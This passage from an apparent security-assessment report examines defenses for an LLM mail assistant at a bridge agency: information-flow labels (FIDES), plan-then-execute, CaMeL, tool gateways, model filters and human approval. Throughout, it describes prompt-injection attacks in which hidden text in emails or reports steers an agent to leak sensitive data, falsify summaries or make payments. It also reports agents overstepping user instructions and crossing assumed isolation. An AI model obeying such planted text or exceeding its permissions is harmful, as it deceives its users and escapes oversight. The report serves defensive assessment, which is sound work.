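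### Labels that follow the data

A gateway that checks only a tool call's arguments can't detect when an unmarked summary reveals a bridge's weak points. Labels that record what the model has read avoid this problem because the gateway can check them instead of the message's wording. Engineers call this *information-flow control*.

Microsoft's FIDES is a detailed example. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. Suppose the model reads the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and then writes a message $y$. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then

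$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

Only people who may read every input may read the message. Nobody can tell which inputs the model used, so FIDES assumes it used them all. The gateway sends the message only if all its recipients are in $R(y)$.

Suppose all agency staff may read the inspection report, but only the engineer and the contractor may read their email thread. After the assistant has read both, only the engineer may read what it writes. The gateway blocks a message to the contractor even if the model paraphrases the report, translates it or just writes "hello". It also blocks a message to a colleague, who may read the report but wasn't on the thread.

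That last block protects very little, and such blocks accumulate as a session goes on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. One response is to estimate which inputs affected the output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) reports a method that removed half of the unnecessary labels in tests on one agent, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. The agency would then be relying on a measured failure rate again, which it hoped to avoid by using labels.

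The trust label works similarly. If any input is untrusted, FIDES treats the model's next call as untrusted too, and a policy can allow only trusted calls to take actions with serious consequences. Once the assistant had read the stranger's email, it could no longer send mail on its own initiative.

The agency would have to combine the two labels differently from the way Microsoft did in its tests. The email policy in those tests allowed a message to go to someone outside $R(y)$ as long as no untrusted data had influenced the call. That makes sense for a person who is entitled to share their own mail. The agency's ban on sending CUI outside has no such exception, so its gateway would have to enforce the reader label every time.

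### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

An agent can also decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker might have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees. In the strictest, the model only picks from a menu of prepared actions and never sees the results.

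Their *plan-then-execute* design is more useful to the agency. For the engineer's request to send the contractor whatever is still needed, the model would write a fixed plan:

1. Find this week's mail about the bridge.
2. List what the contractor still needs.
3. Find those documents.
4. Write to the contractor's address, which the engineer has supplied.

The stranger's email comes in at step 2, after the plan is fixed, so it can't add a fifth step or change the address in step 4. It can still affect which documents the assistant picks and what the message contains, so the contractor might receive details of the bridge's weak points. The agency still needs labels to protect the message's contents.

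In Willison's *dual LLM* design, one model plans and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, such as "contractor's list", which the first model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this design further. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary software runs it and checks each tool call against a policy based on where the data came from. Unlike a fixed plan alone, this check can block the message in step 4 if its text came from the inspection report. But according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), some Python features make it difficult to analyze a program without running it, so an assessor would find the result harder to verify than a page of rules.

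FIDES also uses variables, but only for data that would otherwise restrict what the agent can do next. This keeps more of the agent's tools available, but it requires extra calls to a model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the added running time of such designs as a practical limit for agents that have to respond quickly.

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If the engineer asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the right action depends on the mail. Costa and colleagues suggest giving the planning model only a yes, a no or a choice from a short list, which leaves too little room for an attacker's instructions. An attacker could still change a no to a yes, and Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their tests.

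### Attacks stopped and work lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using a standard attack that names the tools available to the agent. They compared it with an ordinary agent, with the policy checks on and off, and averaged the results over five runs. The attack counts below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the task figures, measured without an attack, are averages across AgentDojo's four settings.

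| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks on both agents, but the ordinary agent then completed only about half as many tasks. FIDES's variables recovered some of the lost work, and recovered more with o1, a stronger reasoning model that used them better. Both models are old, and a current one would probably lose less. Some of the loss is deliberate, though, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are meant to prevent.

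The zeros exclude some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. In some of these the policy had blocked the call, and in others it permitted the action, such as adding a calendar event with no guests. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as making it praise a hotel.

In its best-known result, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations, and that it stopped every attack for some models. The policies and models differ too much to tell from these figures whether CaMeL or FIDES is better.

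All these tests used fixed attacks. Better attacks would probably have raised the 21 successes against FIDES without checks, but this limitation matters much less for the tests in which no attack succeeded. If the labels and policy are correct, a more persuasive email can make the model write the forbidden call more often, but the gateway will still block it.

### A claim that leaves the model out

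This changes what the assessor has to establish. Let $M(x)$ be the tool call that the model writes after reading $x$, and let $B_s$ be the calls that would send CUI outside when the session is in state $s$. Without a tool gateway, the agency has to claim that the model never writes such a call:

$$M(x) \notin B_s \quad \text{for every input } x$$

With a gateway $G$, it can claim instead that the gateway blocks every such call:

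$$G(a, s) = \text{block} \quad \text{for every call } a \in B_s$$

Putting the control in code outside the model changes the claim being tested from "the model will not send it" to "no output of the model can cause it to be sent". The second claim doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the assessor can disconnect the model, write tool calls in a script and submit them directly to the gateway.

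Most of the difficulties with testing the assistant disappear for this control. A repeated call gets the same answer because the gateway draws no random numbers. The assessor doesn't need to invent persuasive emails, since the script can submit the call that the most persuasive email would have produced. The test also involves no model that might recognize it as a test. The finding remains valid if the model changes, as long as the gateway, labels and tools stay the same.

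The assessor can also generalize from a few tests again. Suppose the gateway's decision to send a message depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether all recipients are inside the agency, whether the session has touched CUI, and whether the engineer typed any outside addresses. The assessor can then test one message for each of the eight combinations, as with the mail gateway's four combinations. Fuzzing also becomes practical, because a program can submit a million unusual calls overnight and flag any labeled message that reaches an outside mailbox, without anyone having to read and judge the messages.

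Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labels like theirs guarantee only that data won't flow directly into a forbidden place. Someone who can watch which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about what it has read. Preventing that would block too much ordinary work.

### Testing the bridge agency's tool gateway

Suppose the agency adopts this policy for its assistant:

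1. Every tool runs with the permissions of the person who has signed in.
2. The assistant can search files, read mail and send mail, and has no other tools.
3. Every inspection file carries the label "CUI", as does any other file or message with the official marking.
4. Once the model has read anything with that label, every message it writes in the session carries the label too and keeps it after delivery.
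5. The gateway sends labeled messages only to agency addresses. It sends an unlabeled message to an outside address only if the user typed that address in the request.

The assessor signs in as an engineer and submits these calls from a script, with the model disconnected:

| What the session has read | Call | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing labeled | "Meet at ten" to the contractor, whose address the engineer typed | Send |
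| Nothing labeled | The same message to an outside address that appears only in an email | Block |
| Inspection report | The report, attached to a message to a stranger | Block |
| Inspection report | "Hello" to the contractor | Block |
| Inspection report | A summary to the engineer's own mailbox | Send with the CUI label |
| Inspection report | A summary to a colleague, with a stranger in blind copy | Block |
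| Inspection report | A summary to an outside domain that ends in the same letters as the agency's | Block |
| In a new session, the summary from the engineer's mailbox | Any message to the contractor | Block |
| Nothing labeled | Open a personnel file that the engineer may not see | Refuse |
| Nothing labeled | Delete an email | Refuse, since the policy provides no such tool |

The calls that should succeed are as important as those that should be blocked, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass every test of the blocked calls. The new-session test checks whether a label is preserved through the mail system, which is also relevant to AC-4's statement about information flow within the system.

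Suppose two calls give the wrong result. The gateway lets through the summary blind-copied to a stranger because it checks only the main recipients, and the call to delete an email works because a developer left that tool connected after early trials.

AC-3 (access enforcement) requires a system to enforce the access that the agency has approved. The file server blocked access to the personnel file, and the assessor confirms from the configuration that every tool uses the engineer's login, so the finding is "satisfied".

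Because of the blind copy, the assessor records the AC-4 finding on flow between connected systems as "other than satisfied". The developer then updates the gateway to check all recipient fields. The assessor reads the changed lines, repeats the full set of calls, and revises the finding to "satisfied". A short retest is enough, as it was for the compressed archive, because the assessor can see how the change corrects the fault.

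AC-6, least privilege, limits users and programs to the access their tasks require. The engineer may delete their own mail, so the extra tool doesn't violate AC-3. But the assistant doesn't need the tool, so the finding for AC-6 is "other than satisfied" until the developer removes it.

The assessor could then write the AC-4 finding like this:

*The tool gateway blocked every test call that would have sent labeled data outside the agency. Its code treats all other such calls in the same way. This finding does not depend on which model the assistant uses.*

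Under this policy, once the assistant has opened the inspection report, it can't write to the contractor, even to confirm a meeting, so the engineer has to write the message or start a new session. The agency may therefore want to let a supervisor approve exceptions. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who became less careful as requests piled up. With no gateway behind the reviewer, a hijacked model that kept submitting requests eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Limiting it to one request per session cut this to 17.3% of runs. The reviewer's behavior was an assumption, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a limit on requests is easy to add and an assessor can test it like any other rule.

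### Testing what the finding depends on

The AC-4 finding depends on several assumptions about the system around the gateway. The first is that every route out of the assistant passes through the check. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, tested this for several products by comparing each product's log with the operating system's record of what the agent did. Some actions, such as opening a network connection directly, took effect without the product checking them.

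The bridge agency's assessor can similarly compare the mail server's log with the gateway's. Any message from the assistant's machine that has no matching decision in the gateway's log bypassed the gateway. The assessor should also try to connect from that machine to an outside server, which the firewall should prevent, and check whether the assistant's replies can load images from the web, since a web address can carry stolen text. Before any of this, it's worth submitting one call that the gateway must refuse, as Toyoda and colleagues did, to confirm that the gateway is switched on.

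To check that the gateway is tamperproof, the assessor can sign in with the assistant's account and try to edit the policy, a file's label and the log. All three attempts should fail.

Labels are probably the weakest part in practice. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the test suite used it. The zeros in their results therefore depend on knowing everywhere an attacker can write, and a real agency won't know that. The bridge agency could also fail to label some CUI. If a colleague pastes a paragraph of the inspection report into an ordinary email and forgets the marking, the assistant can read that email and send its contents to the contractor without breaking any rule.

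NIST's idea of a sample works well here because files are separate objects, like the agency's laptops. The assessor can draw 299 files at random from those that a records officer says contain CUI. If all 299 have the label, probably fewer than 1% of the files in that group lack it. Unmarked emails need their own sample, and someone has to read them. The assessor should also copy, convert and forward a few labeled files to see whether the label survives.

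The policy can be wrong even if the gateway enforces it perfectly. In 8 of 288 runs of the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, the agent made a payment that the attacker had asked for. The gateway let these payments through because the policy allowed payments to somebody the user had paid before.

Rules can also block legitimate work. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn two customer service policies into rules, their checking program had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for one policy and 13% for the other. One draft rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before using any tool, including the tools that verify identity. The assessor should go through the rules with the official responsible for the agency's flow policy and look for missing cases. Replaying a month of the assistant's past calls through the gateway would also help. By replaying calls from tasks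 the agent had completed correctly, Yu and colleagues found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to.

Finally, the gateway must not use a language model to make its decisions, or the assessor must again estimate how often a model is wrong. The assessor can look for one in the code and in the list of services that the gateway contacts. Vendors may add a model that screens for suspicious calls, which can be useful. When Aljumaily and colleagues added such a detector and marked untrusted text for the model, attacks on the strictest gateway fell to zero for both models, although the smaller one also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The AC-4 finding still holds if the added model can only block calls that the rules would have allowed, but if it can approve calls that the rules would have blocked, an attacker only needs to trick it into approving one.

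## Which controls still depend on the model's behavior

The tool gateway can enforce the bridge agency's rule on CUI because ordinary code can compare a label with an address. Many of the agency's other controls don't involve the model, so they need no gateway. A few require a decision that nobody knows how to write as code, and for those the assessor must still judge the model's behavior.

### Sorting the controls

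The table sorts ten controls by what can make the decision. "Ordinary code" means conventional software already makes it. "Movable" means the agency could leave the decision to the model or move it to conventional software. "Judgment" means the decision depends on what a text or action means.

| Control | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IA-2, user authentication | Ordinary code | The login service checks who the engineer is before the model receives a request |
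| AU-12, logging | Ordinary code | The software that runs each tool writes the record |
| SC-13, encryption | Ordinary code | A published algorithm encrypts the data, whatever the data means |
| SC-7, network boundary | Ordinary code | The firewall allows or blocks a connection by its address |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Movable | The file server can check the engineer's login, so the model doesn't have to refuse |
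| AC-4, information flow | Movable | The tool gateway can compare labels with recipients |
| AC-6, least privilege | Movable | An administrator can disconnect tools that the task doesn't need |
| SI-15, output filtering by a model | Judgment | No format defines an acceptable answer in free text |
| SI-4, monitoring by a model | Judgment | The model has to tell suspicious activity from activity that is only unusual |
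| AC-4(15), finding sensitive content in free text | Judgment | Whether a paragraph gives away a weak point depends on what it means |

The standard procedure works unchanged for controls implemented in ordinary code, as long as the model isn't used to carry them out. If a developer had the assistant write its own log of the messages it sent, the log would be no more reliable than the assistant. Isolation also needs to be tested, because METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had communicated across a separation their operators believed was in place.

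The same control can belong to different groups in different systems. Under SI-15, an organization checks that a program's output matches the "expected content", and NIST gives the example of an attack that makes a database return unexpected results. One line of code can check that a program returned a date, but ordinary code can't check, for example, that a mail summary is a fair account of the week's mail and reveals nothing it shouldn't. SI-4 varies in the same way. An alarm for very large file transfers is ordinary code, while a model that reads the assistant's messages for signs of trouble is making judgments.

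NIST made a similar distinction in its 2020 catalog. It classes text as unstructured data, for which organizations may be unable to write rules about sensitivity. AC-4(9) allows a person to review information flows when a fully automated decision isn't possible. A language model can now automate some of those decisions, but it sometimes fails, and the agency has to measure how often.

### Every tool call allowed and the rule still broken

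Suppose the agency's tool gateway works exactly as its policy requires. An engineer asks the assistant to tell a traffic consultant why a lane on one bridge will close next month, and types the consultant's address. The assistant finds three emails. One is an order for new bearings for the east pier, another is a proposal to keep heavy trucks off the bridge until the bearings arrive, and the third is a site schedule that has nobody on duty on weekends. None is an inspection file or has a CUI marking, and a stranger would learn little from any one of them.

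The assistant writes a clear and helpful message explaining that the east bearings could fail under a heavy truck, that the new ones will arrive on March 14, and that the weekend closures need no staff because the site is empty then.

| Tool call | What the gateway checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search the engineer's mail for the lane closure | The engineer's own permissions | Allow |
| Read the order for bearings | The same permissions, and the email has no label | Allow |
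| Read the proposal about trucks | The same | Allow |
| Read the site schedule | The same | Allow |
| Send the explanation to the consultant | Nothing in the session has a label, and the engineer typed the address | Allow |

An outsider now knows where the bridge is weakest and when nobody is there, which the agency's rule forbids, even though no attacker took part. An assessor who submitted the same five calls from a script would have expected the gateway to allow them all. The AC-4 finding about labeled data is still correct.

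*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how an action that is acceptable by itself can complete something the user has forbidden. The agency could label all mail about repairs, but the assistant could then never write to an outsider after reading any of it. Staff who deal with contractors all day would soon ask for the rule to be removed. To block this message and still allow an ordinary one about a lane closure, someone or something has to judge what the three facts reveal together.

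### False summaries and bad choices

A gateway also can't check whether the assistant's answer is true. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarize a $500 invoice but receives a hidden instruction to report $50. The agent writes a summary, as the user asked, and makes no additional tool call that a gateway could block. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), checks on actions do nothing about this kind of attack, and the exposure grows as people act on more agent-written text.

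At the bridge agency, a contractor who had done poor work could hide a line in a progress report telling any assistant to describe the new cracks as cosmetic. The assistant would send its summary to the engineer's own mailbox, which the policy allows, and the engineer might postpone an urgent repair.

It's hard to say which control would have failed. No CUI has left the agency, so AC-4 is unaffected. SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to information, but the report on file is unchanged from the one the contractor sent. SI-15 comes closest, but none of NIST's baselines includes it, so the agency could have a finding of "satisfied" for every control in its security plan and still misjudge the bridge.

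The model can also choose badly among permitted actions. NIST's proposed uses for its predictive AI overlay include software that scans résumés and does the first round of screening. "Shortlist" and "reject" are both legitimate results for any applicant, so a gateway can check only that the output is one of the two. The output would pass that check even if an applicant had hidden text in the résumé to sway the model, or if the model were bad at assessing applicants.

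Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help much here, because the decision has to depend on what the applicant wrote. *Adaptive Evaluation* gives a more everyday example, an assistant that adds a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. According to the paper, nobody has a principled account of which tasks like this can be made secure, and this is the deepest open problem in the area.

### A second model as a filter

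The agency could have a second model read every outgoing message and block those that reveal too much. Some of the most detailed public figures on such a filter come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its *auto mode*, a model checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. That filter's error rates can't be applied to the agency, because it judges programming actions rather than emails about bridges, but they do show how much one filter's results depend on the test.

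Anthropic's early figures, quoted in Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*, show that the filter in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of real "overeager" ones. The blog Hyrax reports that the filter blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a later Anthropic experiment. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it did much worse in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous server administration scenarios. It missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and many risky changes got past it because the agent made them by editing files.

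The last column below applies each miss rate to the earlier example, in which the assistant produces two leaks a day, or 500 a year.

| Cases in the test | Missed | Leaks a year after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands in the Anthropic experiment | 11% | 55 |
| Overeager actions from real use | 17% | 85 |
| Ambiguous server administration scenarios | 81% | 405 |

Anthropic may have changed the filter between these tests, but the choice of test cases probably explains most of the difference. A vendor's figure is therefore weak evidence for the agency unless the vendor tested messages like the agency's.

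The last column also assumes that the filter catches the assistant's leaks as often as it caught the test cases, but it may catch them less often. The assistant is most likely to leak something when the leak is hard to recognize, and a second model will often have trouble recognizing it too. A filter would have a fair chance of catching the message to the traffic consultant, which states the weakness openly, but less chance of catching the earlier advice to bring extra supports for the east bearings.

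Staff are likely to switch off a filter that raises too many false alarms, so *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for filters that detect prompt injection, counts harmless inputs wrongly flagged as well as attacks missed. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the agency's filter would wrongly stop 40 of 10,000 messages a day, which a few people could review. At 5% it would stop 500, and staff would probably switch it off within a week.

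For a filter like this, the assessor should rely mainly on the test method. As with the automated grader, the assessor plants known leaks among harmless messages, then measures how many leaks the filter misses and how many harmless messages it flags. The assessor can also examine the configuration to confirm that every message passes through the filter and that ordinary users can't disable it.

An interview alone would establish very little. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's guidance for assessing AI systems under the federal process, lists 100 controls that AI affects and supplies interview questions with expected answers. One question for SI-4 is how the system detects instructions hidden in content. The expected answer has a blank for the names of the detection methods. An administrator could fill in the blank truthfully even if the filter missed four attacks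 in five. Kressel and colleagues offer the questions as a supplement to the normal procedure, and an assessor should use them that way.

NIST's catalog contains a good example of how to report such a test. Under SI-19(8), testers with stated skills and resources try to identify people in an anonymized dataset. NIST says that this can show the anonymization to be insufficient but "cannot prove" that it is sufficient. If a filter stops every leak in a test, an assessor can likewise report that the result does not prove the filter is sufficient.

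### Approval by a person

Under AC-4(9), the agency can put an engineer in the same position to read each message to an outside address and approve or reject it. The assumption in an earlier example that this engineer would catch three leaks in four now looks optimistic.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands is better evidence, because Anthropic also showed the commands to paid testers during programming sessions, each disguised as a routine request. The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. If the agency's engineers did no better than the average tester, their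 review would only lower a leak rate of 1% to 0.86%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and paid testers have less to lose than people protecting their own files. Other researchers found more careful reviewers in the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved an agent's actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 actions (about 40%) that went beyond the participants' instructions. They did far better than the testers, but approval with that error rate is still a poor safeguard for a bridge's weak points.

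Reviewers also fail because the prompt is unclear or because they have turned prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems agents caused with users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a command that looks like a routine installation can run anything hidden in the script it starts. A prompt that asked the engineer only "Send email to the traffic consultant?" would also leave the effect of the action unclear.

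Asking for approval less often may help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual prompts. People may read plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action and state the combined consequence. Few engineers would approve a message under the heading "This tells an outside company which bearings are weak and when the site is empty". But writing that heading takes the same judgment about meaning that the agency wanted from the engineer, so if a model writes it, the engineer's review depends on the quality of the model's warning.

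Approval helps even less against a false summary, because the engineer can check it only by reading the contractor's report, which would make the summary unnecessary.

SP 800-53A treats this kind of review as an activity, so all three assessment methods apply. The assessor can examine the approval log to see how long the engineers spent on each message and how many they rejected, and can interview them about what they would refuse. The most useful evidence would come from a test in which the assessor, with the authorizing official's permission, adds imitation leaks to the normal queue and counts how many the engineers stop. Some of these should arrive late in a long day. Attention falls as workload rises, so the agency should repeat the test if the number of messages doubles, even if nothing else has changed.

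### Narrower permissions

The agency can also let the assistant draft messages to outsiders but not send them, which keeps it from sending the consultant anything. But the engineer then has to send the draft, and so becomes the reviewer again. Narrower permissions also don't prevent the false summary, because an assistant that summarizes mail must be able to read it and write to the engineer.

The bridge agency would do better to have its security staff write the agent's permissions than to leave them to each engineer. In the same user study, some participants wrote their own policies for what the agent could do without asking. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, these policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking participants to approve each action did (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 40 points). When the agent did ask, the policy writers approved 67% of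 the overreaching actions, but they saw a different set of actions from the other participants, so writing a policy may not have made them more lenient.

Permissions also need upkeep. Users of Claude Code can confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what its tools can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Claude Code also has an option that skips all permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. If engineers at the bridge agency have to wait two weeks for a new tool, they will look for an option like that. The agency should therefore let only administrators change the settings.

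Restricting permissions is the easiest of the three patches to assess. The assessor examines the list of permissions and tests it with scripted calls, as with the tool gateway, and the finding still holds if the model changes. NIST's overlay outline also takes this approach, extending least privilege to AI agents as well as people.

### How much is left

Some people conclude that so few controls require judgment that an agency can measure their error rates and accept the remaining risk. The list of 100 controls by Kressel and colleagues supports this conclusion. Only about one in ten clearly requires a judgment about meaning, and others cover emergency power, backups and encryption keys. Some of the controls that require judgment have always been imperfect. Under SI-4(13), NIST suggests building profiles of normal traffic to reduce false alarms and missed attacks, which assumes that a monitoring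 system will have both. Agencies have relied on spam filters and intrusion alarms for decades despite such errors.

Others reply that counting controls is misleading, because agencies don't buy language models to check passwords. Kressel and colleagues name document classification and text summarization among the common uses of machine learning, and NIST chose résumé screening as an example. These tasks consist almost entirely of judgments about meaning. An agency could move every other control into ordinary code and still depend on the model for the work it bought the model to do. NIST has so far given agencies little help with that work, since it has proposed SI-15 for the predictive overlay but hasn't drafted text for it.

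The optimists are probably right about the assessor's workload, and their critics are probably right about the agency's exposure. The agency should judge each task by how much damage a single failure would do and whether anyone could undo it. If the assistant sorts incoming mail by topic and gets one message in a hundred wrong, someone will notice and move it, so measuring the error rate is enough. But if the assistant writes a message that tells an outsider where a bridge is weakest, nobody can take that information back once the message is sent. It would take the 150,000 scenarios calculated earlier to show by trials alone that the agency should expect less than one such leak a year, so the engineer should write messages to outsiders about bridges without the assistant.
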